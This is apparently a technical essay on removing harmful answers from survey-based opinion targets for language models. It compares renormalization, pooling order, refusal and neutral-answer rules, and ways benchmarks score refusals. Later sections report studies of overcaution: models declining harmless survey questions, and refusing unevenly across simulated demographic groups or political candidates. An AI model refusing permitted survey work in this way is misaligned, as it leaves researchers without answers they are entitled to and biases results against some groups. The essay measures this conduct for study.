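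| Group | Morally wrong | "Acceptable" among the remaining answers |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 59% | 38% |
| Democrats | 20% | 39% |
| White evangelical Protestants | 72% | 30% |
| Black Protestants | 55% | 21% |
| Religiously unaffiliated | 13% | 42% |
| Aged 65 and over | 46% | 31% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 30% | 54% |

Party differences support the guess surprisingly well. Republicans condemn homosexuality about three times as often as Democrats do, yet those who don't condemn it split almost identically in both parties. Differences by religion and age are evidence against the guess. In the more disapproving of these groups, people who don't condemn homosexuality are more inclined to call it "not a moral issue" than to call it acceptable. Americans who answered "morally wrong" come disproportionately from such groups, so they would probably lean further towards "not a moral issue" than the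 38-to-62 split implies. This evidence is indirect at best, since an evangelical who condemns homosexuality may differ a good deal from one who doesn't.

A pollster could test the guess properly by leaving the excluded answer off the questionnaire for a random half of the sample. This would be easy with an immigration question, but the moral question would leave people who condemn homosexuality to choose between "acceptable" and "not a moral issue", and many might skip it.

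Without such a test, the survey can only bound each remaining answer's share. If everyone whose answer was removed picks one of the others, the share of answer i lies between p(i), if none of them choose it, and p(i) + h, if all of them do. For the American answer "morally acceptable", the range is 23% to 62%. If the removed 39% divided like the white evangelicals who gave one of the remaining answers, the result would be about 35%, close to the 38% from renormalization. For Nigeria, the range is 1% to 97%, and the renormalized figure of 25% is based on about 40 people.

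## Groups with different shares of excluded answers

Renormalizing a single distribution keeps the ratios between acceptable answers, but many targets combine several distributions, such as those of the demographic groups in OpinionQA. Statisticians call averaging distributions "pooling", and they usually weight each group by its size. If a developer both pools groups and excludes answers, the order of the two steps changes the target.

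### Pooling first or renormalizing first

Suppose a population consists of two equally large groups, A and B, with made-up opinions:

| | Excluded answer | X | Y | Fringe view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Group B | 70% | 9% | 18% | 3% |
| Both groups pooled | 40% | 34.5% | 22.5% | 3% |

A developer who pools first starts from the last row, where h is 40%, and divides the remaining shares by 0.6. A developer who renormalizes first divides A's remaining shares by 0.9 and B's by 0.3, then averages the two results.

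| | X | Y | Fringe view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, renormalized | 66.7% | 30% | 3.3% |
| Group B, renormalized | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Pool, then renormalize | 57.5% | 37.5% | 5% |
| Renormalize, then pool | 48.3% | 45% | 6.7% |

Pooling the groups first gives X a 20-point lead over Y and keeps the population's ratio of X to Y, which is about 1.5. Renormalizing each group first reduces the lead to about three points and the ratio to about 1.1, even though it keeps the ratio within each group.

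Suppose each group has 100 members, and 90 people in A and 30 in B gave acceptable answers. If we pool the groups before renormalizing, A supplies 75% of these 120 people and B supplies 25%. Renormalizing within each group before pooling keeps the groups at 50% each.

For any number of groups, let w(g) be group g's share of the population, h(g) its excluded mass and q(g, i) its renormalized share for answer i. The group's original share for that answer is (1 − h(g)) · q(g, i), so pooling first gives

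q(i) = Σ w(g) (1 − h(g)) q(g, i) / Σ w(g) (1 − h(g)).

This averages the renormalized groups, with each group's effective weight proportional to w(g) · (1 − h(g)). A group therefore loses influence over the choice between acceptable answers as its share of excluded answers rises.

With two groups, the two orders differ on answer i by

(effective weight of A − population share of A) × (A's renormalized share − B's renormalized share).

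For X, this is 0.25 × 36.7 points, or about 9 points. The difference is zero if both groups have the same h or the same distribution over acceptable answers.

American answers about homosexuality, broken down by party, come close to the second case. Excluding "morally wrong" would give equally large groups of Republicans and Democrats effective weights of about 34% and 66%. But the remaining answers divide almost identically in both parties, so the order hardly matters.

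The order of pooling and renormalizing matters a great deal for Sweden and Nigeria. If a developer gives the two countries equal weight and pools their answers before renormalizing, Swedes supply 94 of every 98 remaining answers, and "morally acceptable" gets 69%. If the developer renormalizes each country first, that answer gets 48%.

The order of pooling and renormalizing can change which answer comes first. If group B were 60% of the population in the made-up example, pooling first would give X 54% and Y 40%, while renormalizing first would give X 45% and Y 48%. The two orders produce different top answers whenever B is between about 55% and 79% of the population.

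### Reasons for each order

Pooling the groups before renormalizing gives equal weight to everyone who gave an acceptable answer. If the developer renormalizes each group first, each of the 30 remaining people in B counts as 3.3 people, and each of the 90 in A counts as 1.1. It's hard to justify giving one supporter of X three times the weight of another just because more people in her group gave a harmful answer.

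Pooling first is also less sensitive to small samples. Because of rounding alone, Nigeria's renormalized share for "morally acceptable" could be anywhere from 13% to 38%. If the developer renormalizes first, the combined target keeps half of that uncertainty and could range from about 42% to 55%. If the developer pools first, the same rounding changes the result by about half a percentage point either way.

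The case for renormalizing first is that the population is half A and half B. Pollsters make a similar adjustment when few people in a group respond, by giving each response from that group more weight. If a target is meant to represent a whole country, it seems odd to shrink a group's influence because of the answers some of its members gave.

This argument is strongest when the exclusion itself is controversial. A developer might pool Americans' answers about homosexuality and then exclude the answer that it is morally wrong. Atheists rarely give that answer, so they would get about three and a half times as much influence over the remaining answers as an equally large group of white evangelicals, even though the developer may have wanted only to keep a hurtful opinion out of the model's replies.

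Renormalizing first can also give a better guess about what people would choose if the excluded answer were unavailable. *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (Pearl, 2017) describes a town with three restaurants and two types of taxi driver. One type, 10% of the drivers, always takes passengers to restaurant 3. The other 90% take eight-ninths of their passengers to restaurant 1 and the rest to restaurant 2. Overall, 80% of passengers end up at restaurant 1 and 10% at each of the others.

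Now suppose passengers tell their drivers to avoid restaurant 1. If we rescale the town-wide shares, we predict that half the passengers will go to each remaining restaurant. But the first type of driver still goes to restaurant 3, and the second type has only restaurant 2 left. If we rescale within each type instead, we predict that 90% will go to restaurant 2 and 10% to restaurant 3, which is correct if the drivers keep to their habits.

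Pearl uses the example to argue that town-wide shares can't settle the question unless we also know how each driver reacts to having fewer options. He presents the argument as a debate between two imaginary analysts. One calls it "utterly ad hoc" to assume that the ratios stay the same at the population level. The other replies that the equal split is still the best guess for someone who has no reason to believe in the two types.

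People of different religions and ages answer opinion surveys differently, which gives developers reason to believe that a population contains distinct groups. But a developer who renormalizes within B assumes that the 70 people who gave the excluded answer would otherwise divide like the other 30. Y's 60% in that group comes from only 18 people in 100, and the 70 may well differ from the 30.

The result also depends on where the developer draws the boundaries between groups. Suppose B consists of two equally large halves, B1 and B2:

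| | Excluded answer | X | Y | Fringe view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 90% | 0% | 9% | 1% |
| B2 | 50% | 18% | 27% | 5% |

The figures for B1 and B2 average to B's original figures. But if the developer renormalizes B1 and B2 separately and then pools everyone, the population's target becomes 42% for X, 51% for Y and 7% for the fringe view. Y now leads, although nobody's opinion has changed. Pooling everyone before renormalizing gives the same result however the developer divides the population.

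Finer groups don't necessarily bring the target closer to the truth, either. In the extreme case, every person is a separate group, and people who gave the excluded answer have no acceptable answers to rescale. The developer can only drop them, which gives the same target as pooling everyone's answers before rescaling.

If the target should describe the people who gave acceptable answers, the developer should pool the groups before renormalizing. If each group should keep its full weight, the developer should renormalize within each group first, and should choose the groups before seeing which answers each grouping favours.

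### False differences between groups and over time

Renormalized shares are also misleading when a developer compares the groups without pooling them. In both A and B, 3% of people hold the fringe view. After renormalization, the shares become 3.3% in A and 10% in B, so the view looks three times as common in B. The entire difference comes from the amplification factors, which are 1.1 in A and 3.3 in B.

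The same thing happens when prejudice declines over time. Suppose that 3% of South Africans held some acceptable fringe view both in 2013 and in the recent survey, while the excluded answer "morally wrong" fell from 62% to 49%. In the renormalized targets, the fringe view falls from 7.9% to 5.9%, a drop of about a quarter, even though its actual support didn't change. If its support had instead grown from 3% to 4%, its renormalized share would have gone from 7.9% to 7.8%, hiding the growth.

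Renormalization can also reverse the relationship between two answers. Across the six countries whose figures on homosexuality appear earlier, the shares answering "morally acceptable" and "not a moral issue" tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.75 on a scale from −1 to 1. Renormalizing without "morally unacceptable" and the missing answers forces the two remaining shares to add up to 100%, whatever people in those countries think. One share can then rise only if the other falls, so their correlation becomes exactly −1.

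Geologists faced this problem long before anyone built targets for language models. They often describe a rock by the percentages of its ingredients, which always sum to 100%. Statisticians call such data compositional. Aitchison's *Compositional Data Analysis* uses the term "closure" for dividing a set of amounts by their total. Keeping only some of the ingredients and applying closure to them produces a subcomposition. A renormalized target is a subcomposition of the survey's answers.

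*Aitchison's Compositional Data Analysis 40 Years On* (Greenacre, Grunsky and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with 6,799 soil samples from Northern Ireland. Across all 52 elements, the shares of lanthanum and yttrium have a correlation of 0.479. A geochemist who keeps only the nine rare earth elements and rescales them to 100% finds a correlation of −0.344 in the same samples. *Compositional Data and Log-ratio Analysis* (2017) gives a similar example, in which dropping one of four fatty acids changes the correlation between two others from 0.357 to −0.139.

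Aitchison's remedy is to compare ratios. He asks that a scientist with the full data and one with a subcomposition reach the same conclusions about the ingredients in both datasets. Ratios meet this requirement because closure divides both numbers by the same total. Group A has one holder of the fringe view for every 20 supporters of X, and group B has one for every three. Renormalization changes neither ratio, so a developer can safely compare them.

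The ratios correctly show that the fringe view is more common in B *relative to X*, because X has so few supporters there. But the developer needs the original shares to learn that the fringe view is equally common in both groups.

Aitchison makes a similar point with a planter outside his house. A sample taken in the evening is three parts water, two parts soil and one part seed. One taken the next morning is six parts water, two parts soil and one part seed. Rain may have doubled the water overnight, or wind may have blown away half the soil and half the seed. Either would produce the same proportions, so he would need other evidence, such as an empty rain gauge, to tell which happened.

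A developer comparing two renormalized targets has the same difficulty, but one who knows h can recover each original share by multiplying the renormalized share by 1 − h. Anyone who publishes an altered target should therefore publish h for each group and year. In the soil data, Greenacre and colleagues can ignore the original total because it depends only on how much material the laboratory processed. In a survey, the remaining total is worth reporting because it is the share of people who gave an acceptable answer.

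Small distortions may not matter. Greenacre and colleagues argue that results for part of a composition don't need to match those for the whole exactly, as long as they are close enough for practical purposes. Their argument concerns ways of transforming the data, and they find that mismatches often matter less when there are very many components. A survey question has only a few answers, but the same tolerance is reasonable when h is small or similar across groups. If two groups have excluded masses of 5% and 6%, a 3% fringe view becomes 3.16% in one and 3.19% in the other, a difference too small for any survey to detect.

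### Rules that work in either order

The conflict between pooling and renormalizing also appears in philosophical work on how a group should combine its members' beliefs. In an example from *Imaging all the People* (Leitgeb, 2016), two people consider three possibilities for what is in a fruit basket.

| | Apple and banana | Pear only | Apple only |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
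| Second person | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Average | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

They then learn that the basket contains no banana. The usual way to update is to rule out the banana and rescale the other two probabilities, as renormalization does. If each person does this separately, their probabilities for an apple become 1/5 and 1/2, which average to 7/20. If they average their beliefs before updating, the probability of an apple is 1/3.

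Stewart and Ojea Quintana, in *Learning and Pooling, Pooling and Learning*, review the reasons for wanting the order of pooling and learning not to matter. If it does matter, someone who controls the timing of new information could use it to strengthen certain opinions in the group, and somebody has to work out which order is correct. Both reasons apply to a target distribution. In the two-group example, a developer who prefers X can add nine points to its share by pooling first.

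One solution is to average the groups by geometric pooling, which Stewart and Ojea Quintana discuss. This method multiplies the groups' shares for each answer instead of adding them. For two equally large groups, it then takes the square root of each product and rescales the results to total 100%. Pooling before or after renormalization gives the same result, which in the two-group example is 48.1% for X, 45.7% for Y and 6.2% for the fringe view.

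However, geometric pooling gives inaccurate population shares. If A and B are pooled before any exclusion, the fringe view gets 4%, even though 3% of each group, and therefore 3% of the population, holds it. Geometric pooling also gives zero probability to any answer missing from one group. In Pearl's town, each restaurant is missing from the list of one type of driver, so they all get zero.

Stewart and Ojea Quintana prefer to keep every distribution between those of the group's members instead of a single average. This also gives the same result whether the excluded answers are removed before or after the distributions are combined. For A and B, X's share would range from 30% to 66.7%. Such a range is a fair way to report the disagreement, but a model has to draw its answers from one distribution.

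Leitgeb keeps ordinary averaging but changes where the ruled-out probability goes. Suppose the two people know that someone has taken any banana that was in the basket. A basket that held an apple and a banana would now hold only an apple, so each person moves the whole probability of the first possibility to the third. Their probabilities for an apple become 1/3 and 2/3, which average to 1/2. Averaging before moving the probability also gives 1/2.

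Moving probability to the most similar remaining possibility is the philosopher David Lewis's method of imaging. In its general form, a possibility may divide its probability among several others in fixed fractions. Applied to survey answers, this is a fixed-transfer rule, meaning any rule in which the destination of an excluded answer's probability does not depend on how popular the answers are. If T(j, i) is the fraction of answer j's probability that the rule moves to answer i, the new share of answer i is

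Σ p(j) · T(j, i),

where the sum runs over all the original answers j. The fractions for each j add up to 1. An acceptable answer normally keeps all its probability, so T(i, i) is 1 for that answer.

As Leitgeb presents it, a theorem in *Imaging and conditionalization* (Gärdenfors, 1982) shows that a rule gives the same result whether it is applied before or after pooling, for every set of distributions and every choice of weights, if and only if it is a fixed-transfer rule.

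One half of the proof is short. If groups A and B have weights a and 1 − a, pooling first gives

Σ [a · pA(j) + (1 − a) · pB(j)] · T(j, i)
= a · Σ pA(j) · T(j, i) + (1 − a) · Σ pB(j) · T(j, i).

The developer gets the second line by applying the rule to each group and then pooling. This step works because T is the same in both groups.

The other half shows that no other kind of rule can do this. Any population can be divided into unanimous groups, one for each answer people gave. Group A, for instance, divides into unanimous groups of 10%, 60%, 27% and 3%. If the order never matters, applying the rule to each unanimous group and pooling the results must give the same target as applying it to all of A. In a unanimous group, one answer has 100%, so the result can depend only on which answer that is. These results give the fractions T, which are therefore the same for every population.

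Renormalization fails this test because it moves the excluded probability in proportion to the acceptable answers' popularity. In group A, 66.7% of the excluded probability goes to X and 30% to Y. In group B, 30% goes to X and 60% to Y. After pooling, the fractions are 57.5% and 37.5%. The same excluded answer therefore has a different destination each time. (For a unanimous group that gave the excluded answer, renormalization has no result at all, because it would divide zero by zero.)

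The theorem concerns degrees of belief, and applying it to opinion shares goes beyond what Leitgeb's paper claims. The mathematics still applies, since it requires only that the shares are never negative and add up to 1. The fruit basket example fits less well, because removing a banana leaves a known set of fruit, while removing an answer from a questionnaire doesn't reveal what its supporters would say instead.

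One part of the comparison does fit. Leitgeb recommends rescaling when people learn that the banana was never there, and imaging when they learn that someone may have taken it. Excluding an answer is more like taking the banana, because the developer removes an opinion that respondents still hold, rather than discovering that nobody holds it.

The refusal rule, the neutral-answer rule and the nearest-view rule all pass the test if each excluded answer's share moves to the same answer in every group. Under the refusal rule, for example, the model refuses 10% of the time for A and 70% for B, which averages to 40%. Applying the rule to the pooled population also gives 40%. The developer only has to include refusal in the list of possible answers, with an original share of zero.

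The nearest-view rule can easily break the condition about destinations. Suppose the excluded answer is equally close to X and Y, and the developer divides its probability between them according to their popularity. X then gets 58.7% if the developer pools the groups before applying the rule, but 49.6% if the rule is applied to each group before pooling. Pearl notes that sharing probability among the nearest options in this way violates an assumption behind Gärdenfors's proof. Splitting the probability equally between X and Y avoids the problem, and X gets 54.5% in either order.

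A developer might also have good reasons to choose different destinations for the excluded share in different groups, perhaps because the same answer means different things in two countries. The developer then has to apply the rule before pooling the groups, because the pooled figures don't show which group gave the excluded answers.

Passing the test doesn't make a rule sensible. A developer could move all the excluded probability to the fringe view, which would give it 43% in either order, although only 3% of people hold it.

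## Replacing excluded answers with a refusal or a neutral answer

The two simplest fixed-transfer rules move all the excluded mass to either a refusal or a neutral answer. On the immigration question, the obvious candidate for a neutral answer is "keep the present level".

| Reply | Survey | Refusal rule | Neutral-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1) Expel residents of one religion | 12% | 0% | 0% |
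| (2) Admit nobody | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| (3) Admit fewer | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| (4) Keep the present level | 28% | 28% | 40% |
| (5) Admit more | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| (6) Open the borders | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Refusal | 0% | 12% | 0% |

The refusal rule replaces the excluded 12% with refusals, so readers can see that answers were removed. The neutral-answer rule hides the removal by attributing to those people an opinion they didn't give.

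### Refusing an answer or refusing the question

A developer who wants refusals could also make the model always decline the immigration question, but that is a far bigger change. Under the refusal rule, 12 replies in 100 are refusals. If the model always declines, all 100 are, and the replies no longer represent the 88 people who gave acceptable answers either. The total variation distance from the survey is 0.12 under the refusal rule and 1, the maximum, if the model always declines.

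The refusal rule is also harder to build, because the model, or a program around it, has to draw an answer from the survey distribution and then check whether that answer is on the excluded list. A model that has only learned to recognize sensitive questions can't do this, because the question is the same whichever answer is drawn.

The difference shrinks when h is very large. In the Nigerian figures on homosexuality, h is 96%, so someone who asked the model 20 times would have a 44% chance of getting only refusals, and could easily conclude that it never answers.

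### What refusals reveal

A developer who adopts this rule discloses h, intentionally or not, because anyone who asks a question often enough can estimate h from the refusal rate. In 1,000 independent replies to the immigration question, the share of refusals would usually fall within two points of 12%. This disclosure is mostly an advantage, since people comparing two groups need h to interpret the results. If a model refuses 5% of the time for Swedes and 96% of the time for Nigerians, they can see how much of each country's opinion is missing.

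Refusals disclose less when the developer excludes several answers. If "admit nobody" were also excluded, the model would refuse 20% of the time, and nobody could tell from the replies that 12 of those percentage points came from expulsion and eight from a closed border. When only one answer is excluded, a refusal practically reveals it. Suppose a model emulates respondents one at a time, and a simulated farmer answers every question except the one about immigration. A reader who knows the rule can work out what the farmer would have said. The rule still keeps the model from voicing the opinion, which most developers probably care about more than keeping it secret.

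Readers can't assume a refusal stands for an excluded answer if the model also refuses for other reasons. In India, 59% of respondents called homosexuality morally unacceptable and 14% gave no answer. If the target represents both groups by a refusal, the model refuses 73% of the time, and the reader can't tell the two groups apart. The developer can avoid this by using different wording for each, such as "I'd rather not say" for respondents who declined to answer and "this answer is withheld" for those whose answers were excluded.

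### Asking again

Many people who get a refusal will repeat the question. If they keep asking until the model answers, the answers they get will have the same distribution as if the model had used renormalization instead of refusals.

To see why, suppose that each reply is an independent draw. The model gives acceptable answer i with probability p(i) and refuses with probability h. For i to be the first real answer, and to arrive on the k-th attempt, the model must refuse k − 1 times and then give i, which has probability h^(k−1) · p(i). Adding up all the possible values of k gives

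p(i) · (1 + h + h² + h³ + …) = p(i) / (1 − h).

This is exactly the renormalized share. "Admit fewer", at 30% on the first attempt, ends up at 34.1%.

A user who asks at most n times gets answer i with probability p(i) · (1 − hⁿ)/(1 − h). With h at 12%, a single repeat is enough to raise "admit fewer" to 33.6%, and only 1.4% of users are still without an answer. A user who keeps asking until they get an answer needs 1/(1 − h) attempts on average, which is the same as the amplification factor. This average is 1.14 for the immigration question and 25 for the Nigerian one, where most people would give up.

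When a target combines several groups, repeated questions also bring back the problem of whether to pool or renormalize first. Take the two equally large groups from the earlier example, with excluded masses of 10% and 70%, and suppose the model picks a group at random, then an answer from that group. If it picks a new group on each attempt, persistent users get answer X 57.5% of the time, the same as if the developer had pooled before renormalizing. If it keeps the same group, they get X 48.3% of the time, the same as if the developer had renormalized each group before pooling. An implementation detail, such as whether the model keeps the same group between attempts, can therefore change an answer's share by about nine percentage points.

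The proof assumes that draws are independent, but in real conversations they often aren't. A model that can see its own earlier refusal may be more likely to refuse again. A developer can also make refusals persistent by computing the random draw from the user's account and the question, so that the same person always gets the same reply. This protects the 12%, at least until the user rewords the question or opens a second account, but it also means that an unlucky user never gets an answer.

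### Benchmarks that drop refusals

An evaluator can undo the refusal rule by discarding the refusals, without repeating any questions. Out of 1,000 replies about immigration, about 120 are refusals and 300 are "admit fewer". Discarding the refusals leaves 880 replies and raises the share of "admit fewer" from 30% to 34.1%.

For OpinionQA, Santurkar and colleagues leave out the refusal option and rescale the probabilities of the other answer letters. To get an alignment score, they divide the Wasserstein distance from the human answers by its largest possible value and subtract the result from 1. In the immigration example, a model that follows the refusal rule and a model with a renormalized target would both score 0.934. A model that refused 99 times in 100 would get a perfect score if its remaining answers matched the survey. The separate comparison of refusal rates would reveal this only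 if the model refused by choosing the refusal option, because the method ignores every reply that isn't one of the listed letters.

GlobalOpinionQA treats refusals differently. Some of its questions list "DK/Refused" (DK stands for "don't know") as an option, and the Jensen–Shannon distance that Durmus and colleagues use doesn't need the options to have an order. A refusal then counts against a model if people rarely refused. If the immigration question had such an option and nobody had chosen it, the distance from the survey would be 0.35 under the refusal rule and 0.25 under renormalization, using base-2 logarithms. The two rules therefore score the same under OpinionQA's method, but renormalization scores better under this one. Durmus and colleagues also start the model's reply with a phrase that leads straight to an option letter, which leaves little room to decline in other words.

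Newer benchmarks tend to remove refusals before scoring. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on 20 datasets of human answers, asking the assistant models to state what percentage of a group would choose each option. When a program couldn't read the reply, Hu and colleagues made the model's output more random and tried again, up to five times. Every model eventually produced usable numbers, so any refusal on the first attempt was discarded. When the percentages didn't add up to 100, they rescaled them. If a model gave expulsion 0% and the other five answers their survey shares, the total would be 88%, and the rescaling would divide each share by 0.88.

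In *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation*, Lee, Perelli and colleagues (2026) had 30 simulated people per demographic group estimate the answers, and told them to make the percentages total exactly 100. One of their sample questions, on the death penalty, offers only "favor" and "oppose", so a simulated person would have no way to withhold an answer. Another, on crime in the respondent's neighbourhood, runs from "very safe" to "not at all safe" and then lists "Refused", with a human share of 0%. The paper scores models partly by Wasserstein distance, which, applied to that list as printed, would wrongly treat a refusal as one step beyond "not at all safe".

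A fair evaluation of the refusal rule would keep all 1,000 replies in the denominator. It would compare the refusal rate with h, and each acceptable answer's share with its original share in the survey.

### How often models refuse survey questions

The refusal rates of existing models matter here because a developer who adds deliberate refusals adds them to whatever refusals the model already produces.

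Wang, Ma and colleagues (*My Answer is C*, 2024) gave six chat models 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, each with the options in ten different orders. They trained a classifier to read the replies, and counted a refusal whenever a model chose the "Refused" option or declined in its own words. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model, refused 51.4% of the time, an often-quoted figure that is now out of date. The largest model in the same family refused less than 10% of the time. Santurkar and colleagues had found low refusal rates, but their method reads only the option letters, not the whole reply.

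The wording of the instructions also affected refusal rates. Five of the six models refused most often under the loosest instruction, which only asked them to select an option, and generally refused less under stricter ones that asked for a single letter. This makes it harder to infer h from a refusal rate, since the rate may depend on how the user phrases the request.

*People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) provides more recent figures. The researchers put 53 items from the European Social Survey to ten commercial models, 20 times each. The items covered 47 questions, three of which came in three versions. The table shows eight of the ten models, and its refusal rates include replies that the researchers couldn't match to an answer.

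| Model | Refusal rate, all 53 items | Refusal rate, the 45 items that every model answered | Items never answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.6% | 0.4% | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5% | 5.0% | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 (high reasoning effort) | 11.2% | 11.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% | 4.1% | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.5% | 7.4% | 7 |
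| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 11.8% | 5 |

People skip these questions much less often than some of the models do. The average respondent answered 45.4 of the 47 questions, a non-response rate of about 3%. Newer models don't consistently refuse less. GPT-5.5 refused less than GPT-5.2, but Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as often as Claude Opus 4.6.

The last column shows how much of this comes from refusing whole questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined seven items on all 20 attempts, and these 140 refusals are about two-thirds of its total. Mistral Medium 3.5 answered every item at least once, but it failed to give a usable answer at least once on 28 of the 45 items in the middle column. Nothing suggests that its refusals replaced harmful answers, although the pattern superficially resembles the refusal rule.

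Wightman and colleagues dropped the eight items that at least one model never answered. Most dealt with controversial subjects or particular institutions. One asked people to place themselves on a scale from left to right, and another asked how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment at work. People also skipped these two questions most often, at rates of 14.9% and 13.2%.

Neither refusal resembles what the refusal rule would do. It's hard to see any position on the left–right scale as harmful. A developer might well exclude the answer "always" to the harassment question, but a model that refuses every time also withholds the answer "never".

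Dropping the eight items was a reasonable way to compare all ten models on the same questions, but it removed some of the most contested subjects. If developers judge an altered target by how well it matches a survey, and leave out every question that a model refuses to answer, they will mostly test the exclusion on questions where it makes no difference.

Refusals can also be more common for some groups of people than for others. *Behavioral Coherence* (2025) describes an abortion survey in which language models played 627 simulated respondents, three times each. Only Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused, for between 8.3% and 10.2% of the respondents in each run. Across the three runs, it refused at least once for 8.1% of the White respondents and 75.0% of those whose race was "Other". Refusals were most common for simulated people who were young, less educated, more religious and not White. The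 reason given in some refusals was that the questionnaire's options stigmatized people who had had abortions, although the survey was about their experience of stigma.

If an evaluator drops everyone who triggered a refusal, 92% of the White respondents remain but only 25% of the "Other" group. If the two groups started out the same size, White respondents would then have almost four times the weight of the "Other" group. Excluding harmful answers shifts the balance between groups in the same way, but the loss from refusals has nothing to do with anyone's harmful opinions.

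*Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), a study of predictions about the 2024 American presidential election, found a similar imbalance between candidates. Claude 3 Haiku often declined to estimate opinions about Kamala Harris but did estimate opinions about Donald Trump. The study omits models from a chart if they declined or gave figures in an unusable form, and warns that the remaining models may be the ones most willing to make confident forecasts.

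A developer who introduces the refusal rule should therefore measure the model's refusal rate for each group before and after. If a model already refuses the immigration question 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, and the rule applies to the remaining 90%, the total refusal rate will be about 21%, and every acceptable answer will fall below its survey share.

### Adding the excluded share to a neutral answer

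The neutral-answer rule avoids these difficulties because every reply answers the question. Users have no reason to ask again, and evaluators have no refusals to drop. However, it is hard to find an answer that is actually neutral.

In the immigration survey, "admit fewer" leads "keep the present level" by two points. After the developer adds the excluded 12% to "keep the present level", that answer leads by ten, and a minister who read the new target would conclude that the current policy is the most popular one. Keeping the present level is itself a choice of one level over all the others, and it disappoints everyone who wanted a lower one. If people asked the model this question a million times, it would answer "keep the present level" about 120,000 more times than the survey justifies.

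The neutral-answer rule also raises the survey average slightly more than renormalization does. It moves 12% of the probability three places towards openness, which raises the average from 3.42 to 3.78, compared with 3.75 under renormalization.

The developer could instead add a new reply, such as "I have no view either way". OpinionQA's method would place this hedge at 3.5, so the 12% would move 2.5 places. The Wasserstein distance from the survey would then be 0.30, compared with 0.33 for renormalization. If the model refused to answer in those cases, OpinionQA's method would discard the refusals and the distance would also be 0.33. The score therefore depends on whether the evaluator classifies a vague reply as a hedge or a refusal, which can be hard to tell apart.

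Many questions have no suitable replacement answer. The death penalty question used by Lee and colleagues has only two answers and no middle option. In GlobalOpinionQA, the question about whether men make better business executives offers two degrees of agreement, two of disagreement and "don't know". The question about favouring nationals when jobs are scarce offers both "neither agree nor disagree" and "don't know". A developer who excludes an answer to that last question has to decide whether to show the people who chose it as neutral or as not knowing, though they may be neither.

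The rule can fail badly, as the Pew question on homosexuality shows. "Not a moral issue" looks like the neutral answer because it passes no judgement. The next table shows the result of adding the "morally unacceptable" share to the "not a moral issue" share.

| Country | "Not a moral issue" in the survey | After the neutral-answer rule | Refusals under the refusal rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 27% | 32% | 5% |
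| Germany | 38% | 43% | 5% |
| United States | 37% | 76% | 39% |
| India | 14% | 73% | 59% |
| Indonesia | 5% | 98% | 93% |
| Nigeria | 3% | 99% | 96% |

In the altered targets, about three-quarters of Americans and nearly all Nigerians say that homosexuality isn't a moral issue. Neither country has such a consensus. The order of the countries is also wrong, because the rule tends to make a country look more relaxed about homosexuality the more its people condemn it. Nigerians were the least likely of the six nationalities in the survey to give this answer, but in the altered targets they are the most likely, well ahead of Swedes.

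A charity might want to know where gay people face the most disapproval and ask a model to stand in for each population. If the model refused whenever it would have given an excluded answer, the charity would get almost no answers for Nigeria and would know that something was missing. If the model gave a neutral answer instead, the charity might decide that Nigeria didn't need its help.

### What people mean by a middle answer

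Survey researchers have studied for decades what people mean by a middle answer, and they have found that several kinds of people already give it. This makes the neutral-answer rule harder to defend, because the rule mixes the excluded answers with theirs.

In *Middle Alternatives Revisited* (2014), Patrick Sturgis, Caroline Roberts and Patten Smith put a follow-up question to people who had answered "neither agree nor disagree". Most had no opinion on the subject and had apparently used the middle answer to avoid admitting it. Only a minority held a view halfway between the two sides.

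People who want to expel a religious minority have an opinion, and it isn't a middle position, so a neutral answer doesn't describe them. Suppose 15% of respondents chose "neither" on some question because they had no opinion, and another 5% because their views were balanced. If the developer adds an excluded 12% to this category, it grows from 20% to 32%, and fewer than one in six of the people in it hold the balanced view that the label describes. A reader could still treat the original 20% as a rough measure of indifference, but the 32% doesn't measure any one attitude.

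The political scientist Adam Berinsky argued in *The Two Faces of Public Opinion* (1999) that some Americans who opposed racial integration in schools hid this from interviewers by saying "don't know". This is the best support from survey research for the neutral-answer rule. If people with a disreputable opinion sometimes choose "don't know" under social pressure, it is a plausible guess at what they would say if their real answer were unavailable.

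However, Berinsky concluded that these answers made the polls misleading, because the public looked more favourable to integration than it was. A developer who copies the behaviour reproduces the same error on purpose. The guess may correctly predict what people would tell an interviewer but give a false picture of what they think. That is enough for a researcher testing a questionnaire, who wants to know what people will tick, but not for someone studying prejudice, who wants to know what they believe.

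Replacing excluded answers with a neutral one also makes the result harder to check. Wightman and colleagues found that some models pick middle options more often than others do, and the model tested by Durmus and colleagues leaned heavily towards "depends on the situation" on one moral question. If the target for "keep the present level" is 40% and the trained model gives it 47% of the time, an auditor who sees only the replies can't tell how much of the excess over the survey comes from the rule and how much from the model's existing tendency to favour such answers. Under the refusal rule, the 28% stays separate, so the auditor can check it.

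### When each rule makes sense

The best argument for the refusal rule is that each remaining opinion appears as often as people hold it, without any assumption about what the other 12% would have said instead. Because the rule preserves these original shares, someone can apply a different rule later.

Critics can fairly reply that people will reintroduce the guess when they use the output, because they tend to forget the missing answers. A journalist who sees 30% for "admit fewer" and 20% for "admit more" may well write that opponents of immigration lead by three to two "among those who answered", without noticing that this renormalizes the distribution. The developer can reduce the risk by labelling the refusals clearly and publishing h, but can't stop people from renormalizing.

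A second objection is that refusals make simulated respondents unsuitable for some uses. A researcher testing a questionnaire on them may take a 39% refusal rate as a sign that a question is badly worded, and rewrite it even though real people would have answered it without hesitation. Distinct wording for withheld answers helps here too, but not when a program requires every simulated respondent to choose an option before the next question can appear.

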